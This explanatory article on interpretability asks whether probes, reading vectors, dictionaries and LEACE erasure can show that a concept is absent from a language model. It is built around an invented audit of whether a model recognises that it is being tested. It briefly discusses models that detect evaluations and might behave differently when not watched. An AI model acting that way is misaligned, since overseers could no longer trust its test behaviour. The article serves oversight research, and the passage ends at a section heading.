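# Can cheap concept reading show that a concept or computation is absent from a neural network?

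## What a claim of absence says, and the two ways of looking inside a network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, as distinct from what the network outputs. Researchers mostly try to show that something is present, for example that a language model represents truth or performs a certain step of arithmetic. A claim of absence instead states that a network lacks some information, representation or computation over a stated set of inputs.

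A developer may want to say that further training has removed a password from a model, and a regulator may want to know whether that is true. The usual evidence for such a claim of absence is a null result, which means that a search didn't find its target. How well a null result supports the claim depends on how the search worked, so this section describes the search tools first.

### Activations, layers and token positions

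Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, and another step transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results to the incoming vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

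The intermediate vectors are the network's activations, one for each layer at each token position. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a 500-token conversation produces 16,000 vectors, or about 65 million numbers.

Most of those numbers have no meaning of their own, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. They assume the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that the hypothesis holds for some concepts, and counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all of them. A search that relies on the hypothesis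 can miss a concept that the network stores in some other form.

### Reading a concept with a probe or a reading vector

In concept reading, a researcher chooses a concept and then looks for it in the activations. The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations.

Building one begins with labelled inputs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, uses 280 entries from an existing dataset about telling tests from real use; one of them quotes a request for a lecture on the critical path method and offers the answers "Testing" and "Deployment". The researcher runs the network on every input and saves the activation *a* at one layer and one token position. She then fits weights *w* and a bias *b* so that

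p = σ(w·a + b)

comes out near 1 for inputs with one label and near 0 for the rest. Here w·a multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure makes small repeated adjustments that reduce the cross-entropy, which is −log p for an input labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an input labelled 0. The network itself does not change. At the end the researcher scores the probe on inputs that she kept out of the fitting.

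A reading vector is simpler to obtain. It is a direction in activation space, taken from contrasting examples, along which a researcher scores a concept. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Representation Engineering*. They use a prompt to ask the model how much of the concept each passage contains, save the activation at the last token, and subtract the activations in pairs. The reading vector is the first principal component of those differences, roughly the line along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 passages are usually enough.

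Many researchers average the differences instead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, do this with 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, they tell the model that it is talking to a real user, and in the other, that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They scale the average to length 1, then score a new prompt by taking the dot product of its activation with that vector.

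Two numbers per activation are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose two pairs of prompts, each pair with one test prompt and one ordinary one, give these activations:

| Prompt | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test, pair 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Ordinary, pair 1 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Test, pair 2 | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Ordinary, pair 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the reading vector is (0.6, 0.8). Along this vector, the test prompts average 6.6 and the ordinary ones 1.6, so the cutoff is the midpoint, 4.1. A new prompt with activation (5, 2) scores 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6 and is classified as a test prompt. A prompt with activation (9, −1) gets the same score, although the two activations are far apart. They differ by (4, −3), which is at right angles to the reading vector, and moving an activation in that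 direction doesn't change its score.

Fitting a linear probe to the same four activations starts in much the same way. With all weights at zero, p is 0.5 for every prompt. The first adjustment to the weights is proportional to the sum of (label − p) times the activation, which is again (3, 4). A step of one tenth that size gives w = (0.3, 0.4). The ordinary prompts then get p = 0.65 and 0.73, which are on the wrong side of 0.5, so the next adjustment lowers the bias. As fitting continues, the prompts with the largest errors count most, and the weights can move away from the plain average difference.

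The choice of prompts matters more than this example suggests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, wrapped each pair around the same task text, and computed the 36 resulting directions in each of ten small open models. Two directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Directions from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël presents this as a finding about the measuring method and takes no position on whether models represent evaluation. An auditor who finds nothing with one reading vector has therefore tried only one wording.

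### Taking the network apart

The more resource-intensive approach starts without a chosen concept. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a large set of learned directions, a few of which add up to approximate any given activation. Researchers use it because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so long as few features are active at once. They usually obtain the dictionary from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a handful of active units. The directions start without labels, so a person or, now often, another language model inspects the texts on which each direction is active and writes one.

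A dictionary breaks up activations but doesn't explain what the network does with them. Mechanistic decomposition aims to explain this by splitting the network into parts and working out what each part computes. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: decomposing the network, forming hypotheses about each part's role, and testing those hypotheses, with a return to an earlier step whenever a test fails. The approach is attractive because it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Researchers who probed for the carrying of digits, which is how a person might do such a sum, would have been looking for the wrong method.

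### Top-down and bottom-up

Zou and colleagues call their approach top-down and mechanistic interpretability bottom-up, a contrast they borrow from cognitive neuroscience. In the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between neurons in circuits. In the Hopfieldian view, it results from representational spaces, which populations of neurons implement through their patterns of activity. Zou and colleagues adopt the Hopfieldian view and make representations their unit of analysis.

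They give several reasons for working from the top. Finding circuits took a great deal of manual effort, which in 2023 confined the method to narrow capabilities. Complex systems also show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour not found in their parts, so a researcher who studies only the parts may miss it. They point out that one can in principle understand a computer program from its assembly code, but that this is seldom a useful level to study. Their most ambitious argument is that circuits probably cannot explain a network fully even in principle, because residual networks, the family that includes transformers, kept working in experiments after researchers removed entire layers.

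The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. A network that still works after losing a layer contains redundancy, but a list of its parts can include the redundant ones. Sharkey and colleagues describe backup behaviour as a problem for current circuit-finding algorithms in particular. The practical argument has held up better. Researchers have since automated some of the manual work, but Sharkey and colleagues judge that fully automating the existing methods would not produce satisfactory explanations.

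The two approaches may not be fully separate. Zou and colleagues allow for overlap. Sharkey and colleagues classify both as mechanistic interpretability, and they note that the search for a circuit usually begins when a human defines a task, which is a top-down step. A standard tool in that search is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation from one run of the model with one from another run and observes the output. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) also lists activation patching among representation engineering methods.

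In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that bottom-up work also needs theory, because researchers have to decide which components to examine, what to perturb and which behaviours to record. They say that neuroscientists tried radical versions of both approaches, found that both were oversold, and eventually combined them.

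The terms are not settled either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic", one of which requires a causal claim while another covers any exploration of a model's internals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes approaches by whether a researcher starts from a candidate algorithm or from a circuit. It cites a 2025 result that neither starting point leads to a unique answer, since many algorithms can fit one circuit and many circuits can fit one algorithm.

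The objection is right about the methods, but the two approaches still differ in whether somebody names the concept before or after the search, and this matters for claims of absence. A probe or reading vector gives an answer only about the concept named in advance, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the limits of probing. A decomposition produces a list of features that researchers name afterwards. To infer that a concept is absent, a researcher must find it missing from the list and have grounds for thinking the list is complete, which is why some researchers hope to list every feature a network has.

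### Why absence is harder to show than presence

To show that a network does not represent a concept, a researcher has to rule it out at every layer and token position, and in every form the representation could have taken. Showing that the network does represent it takes only one layer, one position and one way of reading the activation that together pick out the concept.

Showing that a concept is present still takes work. Probes detect correlations, and a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Noël found that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of two published evaluation-awareness scores, because the test prompts and the ordinary prompts differed in surface form. Zou and colleagues ask for more than a correlation. A researcher can stimulate or suppress the identified activity and watch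 the behaviour, remove it and measure what the network loses, or restore it after a full removal and see what recovers. But all of these tests require a candidate, which a null result does not provide.

A search can miss information that is present in a network, as a case from Heidari and colleagues shows. They applied their reading vector to six open models and measured how well it separated evaluation prompts from real users' prompts. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores above a randomly chosen prompt of the other; 0.5 is chance. Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. In one of them, Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then settled around chance. When they averaged each prompt's score over all its tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds. Given Noël's warning, this separation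 may partly reflect the style of the prompts. Even so, the middle layers contained a difference between the two kinds of prompt that a researcher reading only the last token there would have missed.

Vilas and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a mechanism should ask how likely the method would be to reveal the mechanism's absence. Someone claiming that a concept is absent has to ask instead how likely the search would have been to report the concept if it were there. That probability is the sensitivity of the search.

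### An invented audit

In a hypothetical audit, a developer gives an auditor a 32-layer language model and asks whether the model represents "this conversation is a test". This matters because a model that can detect tests may behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues mention a real case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was under evaluation.

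The auditor gathers 400 conversations, half from safety evaluations and half from ordinary use. For each one, she saves the layer 16 activation at the last token. She trains a linear probe on 300 of these activations and tests it on the remaining 100, again half of each kind. The probe gets 51 right. Guessing would get about 50, so the probe has not learned to tell the two kinds apart.

The developer now wants to publish the sentence "The model does not represent whether a conversation is a test." The auditor's evidence is narrower, because she used one kind of probe to read only one of the 16,000 activation vectors that the model computes in a 500-token conversation.

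## Deciding what is said to be absent

The developer's sentence, "The model does not represent whether a conversation is a test", can mean at least four things. The table orders these meanings by how much the developer would be claiming about the model's inner workings.

| Claim | What it means in the audit | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information | Seeing the activations would not change anyone's estimate of whether the conversation is a test, even with unlimited computing power | Facts about the inputs, or a proof that the network merges test conversations with ordinary ones |
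| No usable information | No predictor in a stated family does better with the activations than without them | A proof, or the loss on new conversations of the best predictor in the family |
| No use | The model's output does not depend on what the activations carry about testing | Interventions on the activations |
| No computation | On no conversation in a stated set does the model work out whether the conversation is a test | An account of the mechanism that covers every conversation in the set |

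Yetman (2025) makes similar distinctions in *Representation in large language models*, arguing that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but Yetman denies that the map represents the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map depends on it. Yetman treats the four conditions as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary, so there is still no agreed test for a missing representation. An auditor does better to avoid the word "represent" and state the specific claim she means.

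### Why activations rarely lose information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a property Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which comes to 1 bit when tests and ordinary conversations are equally common. Write H(Y|h) for the average entropy that remains once an ideal observer has seen the activations h. The mutual information is the difference:

I(h;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|h)

If the activations always left the observer with odds of 90 to 10, H(Y|h) would be 0.47 bits and the mutual information 0.53 bits.

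The network computes h from the input x and nothing else, so h cannot tell the observer anything about Y that x does not. This is the data processing inequality:

I(h;Y) ≤ I(x;Y)

I(h;Y) and I(x;Y) are equal if no two inputs produce the same activations, because the observer can then recover x from h. Recovering x is also processing, so I(x;Y) ≤ I(h;Y), and combining this with I(h;Y) ≤ I(x;Y) makes the two equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, an early transformer, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They had to assume that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, which they thought was a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors.

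Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a theorem for decoder-only transformers, the kind that generates text from left to right. With probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token alone. The theorem assumes that:

- the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite;
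- every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point (the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU qualify, while ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not);
- the initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1;
- the arithmetic is exact.

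In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so it is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one. Training does not change this, because a gradient step cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

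The result is compatible with the fact that parts of a transformer discard information. For example, a normalisation layer can give (1, 2) and (2, 4) nearly the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that the components are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, but language models are invertible when the inputs are restricted. Prompts form a discrete set, and the vectors that would produce nearly the same output need not come from any prompt.

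Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in pairs. They found none in about 5 billion comparisons. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Their algorithm needs the vectors at every token position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

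Real models violate the assumption of exact arithmetic. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a last-token vector. But nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so this gives no reason to expect shared vectors among the conversations an auditor would collect.

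In the audit, this means the activations contain as much information about testing as the conversation does. If the text settles whether a conversation is a test, the activations contain the full bit, and the auditor's 51 correct answers out of 100 are not evidence against that. The claim of no information can still be true if the text gives no clue. For example, if the developer builds its tests by replaying real users' conversations word for word, in the same proportions, then I(x;Y) is zero, and by the data processing inequality so is I(h;Y) at every layer. The auditor can establish this without looking inside the model.

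### What a stated family of predictors can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted coded message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to anyone without unlimited computing power to decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes an activation and returns a probability for each value of Y. The family must also include predictors that ignore the activation, such as a linear probe with zero weights.

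Let H_V(Y|h) be the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](y) that any predictor in V can reach, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest average without the activation. The usable information is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|h)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

The two can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are equal. Together, a and b determine Y, so the mutual information between the activation and Y is 1 bit.

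Now let V be the linear probes, with z = w₁a + w₂b + c. Their cross-entropy is −log₂ σ(z) where Y is 1 and −log₂ σ(−z) where Y is 0. Both curves are convex, so within each group the average loss is at least the loss at the group's average z. The average z is the same in both groups, because both have the mean activation (½, ½). Call it m. The overall loss is then at least

½[−log₂ σ(m) − log₂ σ(−m)]

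which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. A probe that ignores the activation already achieves 1 bit. So H_V(Y|h) and H_V(Y|∅) are both 1, and the usable information is zero.

Suppose the next layer adds a third number, the product ab. Since Y = a + b − 2ab, a linear probe on the three numbers can predict Y with confidence arbitrarily close to certainty, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Such gains don't violate the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information and does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues do call them a violation, but *Data Checklist* (2024) rejects that description because the new feature creates no information and only makes existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual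 information with a property but low usable information about it. Some real models do store concepts nonlinearly.

A linear rule can beat chance even when there is zero usable information. In the XOR example, the rule "answer 1 unless both numbers are 0" is right in three cases out of four, and a cutoff on a + b implements it. Fitting a probe by cross-entropy won't find this rule, because the loss is lowest when both weights are zero. An auditor who claims there is no usable information should therefore name the loss as well as the probe family.

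Her probe may also not be the best one in the family. Pimentel and colleagues had this problem despite a deliberately strong search. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes to predict a word's part of speech and kept the one that did best on validation data. Under their assumption, BERT's vector for a word in context determines the word, so it must carry at least as much information as the vector from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In Turkish, however, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's vectors and only 0.23 bits with fastText's, so the best BERT probe missed at least 0.13 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on such errors. The bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples and are larger for richer families.

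### Counting the effort of extraction

The amount of usable information a predictor extracts is the same whether a researcher needs ten labelled examples to find that predictor or ten million. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing research should instead measure how easily a probe can extract a property, but they leave it to others to define a measure. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

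They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, the two agree on a type of probe and a way of training it, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. The first block costs 1 bit per label, for a yes-or-no property.
2. Both parties train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
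3. The sender encodes the next block with that probe, at a cost of −log₂ p for each label, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits sent. Suppose the sender transmits the labels for the auditor's 300 training conversations in blocks of 20, 40, 80 and 160. If a property is easy to extract, the later blocks might take 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 20 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 68 bits. A harder property might take 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 20 + 40 + 64 + 48 = 172 bits. Probes trained on all 300 conversations could still be equally accurate on both properties. Memorising labels doesn't reduce the total, because the sender encodes each label before the probe trains on it. Voita and Titov also give a version that directly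 counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

In this framework, a null result is a description length of about 300 bits or more, meaning the activations did not help to compress the labels. That result still depends on the type of probe and the number of labels. On the XOR data, a linear probe would need about 1 bit per label no matter how many labels were sent, while a small nonlinear network could start to need fewer after a few blocks. A property that takes 1,000 examples to learn will look absent after 300.

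### Absence as a theorem: LEACE

The XOR argument relied only on both groups having the same mean. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The paper calls this condition linear guardedness. The condition is simple enough that a researcher can edit activations to satisfy it, and can then prove a claim of absence instead of inferring one from a failed search.

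In the previous section's worked example, the test prompts had activations (4, 5) and (6, 4), the ordinary prompts had (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the reading vector was (0.6, 0.8). To erase the difference between the group means, we replace every score along that vector with the overall average, 4.1. This leaves only each activation's position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which is 0.2 and 2.4 for the test prompts and 1.6 and 1.0 for the ordinary ones. Both pairs average 1.3, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

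LEACE removes the same direction but chooses the amounts so that the mean squared change to the activations is as small as possible. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here x is an activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the vectors BERT computed for short biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

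The theorem covers only linear predictors. In the four-point example, the test prompts now lie 1.1 away from the centre and the ordinary ones 0.3 away, so a predictor that measures distance from the centre still separates them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that an edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying other content only if one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted.

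Even for linear methods, the guarantee covers only average convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that when two groups have equal means, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, the ranking measure used in the evaluation-awareness work described earlier. For example, if one group always scores 0 and the other scores 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise, both means are 0, but a random member of the second group has a two-thirds chance of outranking a member of the first.

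Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. If tests score higher than ordinary conversations on coding tasks and lower on medical ones, the two differences can cancel. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore separates global guardedness from guardedness within each task. The biographies may be an example. Before erasure, the profession classifier's rate of correct identification differed by 0.198 between men and women. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, even though no linear probe could predict gender from those vectors overall.

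### If any nonlinear map is allowed

If V were as large as possible, a null result would rule out every form of encoding. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. But by the injectivity result, that estimate should approach the information in the input, and a powerful enough predictor could reconstruct the conversation and then work out from it whether it is a test. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme case. A language model trained to write captions from the output of a fixed image encoder is formally a probe of that encoder, though the language model does much of the processing itself.

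*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions have the same problem. It studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map from activations to new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. She then runs the network on two inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from one run to the other, converts the result back to activations and lets the network finish. The score is how often the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

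Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for the task fits any network under five assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, no layer merges two inputs, every layer has some activation that leads to each output, the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task. If no layer merges two inputs, every layer also keeps all the information about the input, so it would be wrong to claim that a layer has no information about a concept.

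The last assumption proved unnecessary in their experiments. They used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other, and the model had to complete each sentence with the recipient's name. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only in the trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

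The nonlinear map scored low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so it had apparently memorised facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in such analyses. They lean towards the linear explanation for this task but admit that they cannot justify the preference formally.

A developer who claims that no predictor could find the concept will nearly always be wrong. A critic who trains a huge decoder until it finds the concept has shown little about the model, unless the decoder works on new kinds of input and fails on a randomly initialised copy of the model. The two can only have a useful argument if they agree on which family of predictors they are discussing, preferably before anyone runs the search.

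### Use and computation

Belrose and colleagues state that the family V must be expressive enough relative to the model for a claim of no usable information to support a claim of no use. Linear probes don't meet this condition for a middle layer, because the layers above it are nonlinear. In the XOR example, a later layer could compute ab and use the result, although no linear probe could extract Y from a and b. Evidence that the model doesn't use the information has to come from changing the activations and observing the output.

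LEACE makes one such test possible. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase linearly available part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss on predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69, so the model was evidently using the information. If the loss had stayed at 0.69 after the part-of-speech erasure, that would have supported the claim that the model doesn't rely on linearly encoded part of speech to predict that kind of text. In a separate experiment on BERT, erasing the information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although previous research had found that linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers. A low probe score at a layer may therefore be as unreliable as a high one for judging whether the model depends on the information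 there.

A claim that a computation is absent is about what the network does with its activations. Davies and Khakzar similarly distinguish semantic interpretation, which studies what a model represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations it performs on those representations. The activation (a, b) determines the XOR of its two numbers before any layer has computed it. The computation happens where the network forms ab, or some other quantity that makes Y easy to read. A rise in usable information from one layer to the next is therefore some evidence of computation, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence against it, because usable information is an average over inputs. If, in only one conversation in a thousand, a model works out whether it is being tested, the average for this yes-or-no property can rise by at most about 0.001 bits. The auditor's 400 conversations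 would probably not include any such case.

Mutual information can be zero even when the model does the computation every time. If every conversation in the set is a test, the model may recognise each one, but H(Y) is zero and a probe has nothing to predict. The same problem arises with the password that a developer claims to have removed by further training. The password is the same string for every prompt, so a probe trained on ordinary prompts has no labels to learn from. The developer's claim has to be about what the model does on a stated set of prompts, for example that no prompt of up to 200 tokens leads it to reconstruct the password at any layer.

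## How far a failed search should lower belief

The auditor's probe labelled 51 of 100 new conversations correctly. Call the concept present if a linear probe could tell tests from ordinary conversations somewhere in the model's activations, and suppose that before the audit she put the chance of this at 30%. How far she should now lower that figure depends on the sensitivity of her search, q, and on its false-alarm rate, f, which is the probability that it reports the concept when the concept is absent. A null result then has probability 1 − q if the concept is present and 1 − f if it is absent. With π for the prior probability, Bayes' theorem gives

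P(present | null) = π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Her rule might be to report the concept if the probe gets at least 59 of the 100 conversations right. Guessing would do that well 4.4% of the time, so f is about 0.05. The sensitivity is harder to know, so the table shows the results at several sensitivities for 1,000 imagined models like this one, 300 of which have the concept.

| Sensitivity | Null results among the 300 with the concept | Null results among the 700 without it | Probability of presence after a null result |
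| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 15 | 665 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 665 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 285 | 665 | 30% |

The false-alarm rate matters much less. At a sensitivity of 0.5, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 only raises the probability that the concept is present after a failed search from 18% to 21%. The prior has a large effect. Heidari and colleagues found an above-chance AUROC in all six models they examined, which might justify a prior of 90% instead of 30%. A failed search with a sensitivity of 0.95 would then still leave a 32% chance that the concept is present.

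By the same calculation, a null result lowers the probability of presence whenever q is larger than f, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. The reduction can be tiny, however. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate animals probably lived, but so few animals leave fossils that a missing intermediate is only very weak evidence against the shared ancestor. In a weak search, a hit also changes the probability more than a miss does. At a sensitivity of 0.2, a hit would raise the auditor's probability from 30% to 63%, while a miss would lower it only to 27%.

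The slogan is exactly right when q equals f. A fisherman whose net has five-centimetre holes catches no minnows whether or not the lake has any. The auditor looked at the last token, so she is in the same position if the concept can be read only at earlier tokens.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic account. Scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any, and Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. An auditor's auxiliary hypothesis might be that the model would keep the information being sought at the last token of layer 16. It is sensible to check that after a null result, but prompting the check doesn't make the null result stronger evidence of absence. A developer who wants to publish a claim of absence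 needs the probability that the information is present to be low.

### What a probe audit can detect

The sensitivities in the table were assumptions. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derive the statistical part of sensitivity for probes that look for social bias. They start with an auditor who wants to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. She tests the same model on three sets of sentences. Her probe reaches an AUROC of 1.0 on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and 0.70 on a realistic collection where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred sentences with even fewer such mentions, it reaches 0.55, which she can't distinguish from chance.

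In Hai and Li's account, only a fraction α of inputs, which they call the signal purity, carries a marker of the label. The activations of marked inputs form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, one for each label, with the same spread and centres s standard deviations apart. Unmarked inputs form a third cluster halfway between them, and their activations carry no information about the label.

To find the best possible AUROC, draw one input with each label and score both along the best direction. With probability α² both carry a marker, and their average scores differ by s. With probability 2α(1 − α) only one does, and the difference is s/2. Otherwise neither does, and which one scores higher is a coin toss. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

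AUROC_max(α) = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hai and Li call this the purity law. When the clusters are far apart, both Φ terms are close to 1 and the formula reduces to ½ + α(2 − α)/2. That comes to 1.0 when every input carries a marker, 0.755 when 30% do and 0.55 when 5% do. All three of the auditor's scores are therefore compatible with a model in which gender is perfectly readable whenever a sentence mentions it. Under the same assumptions a nonlinear probe can't do better, because the unmarked inputs contain nothing for it to find.

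The next step is to ask how large the AUROC must be before a test would notice. If scores have nothing to do with labels, the measured AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n) when the two labels are equally common. Here n counts the held-out test inputs, both labels together, and not the inputs used to train the probe. A test with false-alarm rate δ detects the concept with probability 1 − γ, known as its power, if the true AUROC exceeds 0.5 by (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/√(3n), where z₁₋δ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For weak signals the purity law gives an excess of about αs/(2√π). Setting the two equal gives the smallest detectable purity:

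α*(n) ≈ 2.05(z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/(s√n)

For a 5% test with 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842, which add up to 2.49. With s = 2 and n = 400,

α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49/(2 × 20) ≈ 0.13

so about 13% of inputs must carry a marker. If only 1% do, n must be about 65,000. The approximation is slightly generous to the auditor, since solving the purity law itself gives 14% and about 76,000.

In the invented audit, a marked input is a conversation that contains some sign of whether it is a test. Suppose 10% of conversations contain such a sign and s is again 2. If the auditor had scored her 100 held-out conversations by AUROC, her test would have had a power of about 22%, close to the third row of the table. A null result would then have lowered her belief only from 30% to about 26%.

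Once the separation s passes about 6, increasing it further does not lower the detection threshold. With 300 test inputs, even the best probe then has only an even chance of detecting a concept that marks 5% to 6% of them. Trained probes do worse. On synthetic data with a known s, Hai and Li found that they needed a purity 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold to detect a concept.

### How well the purity law fits real models

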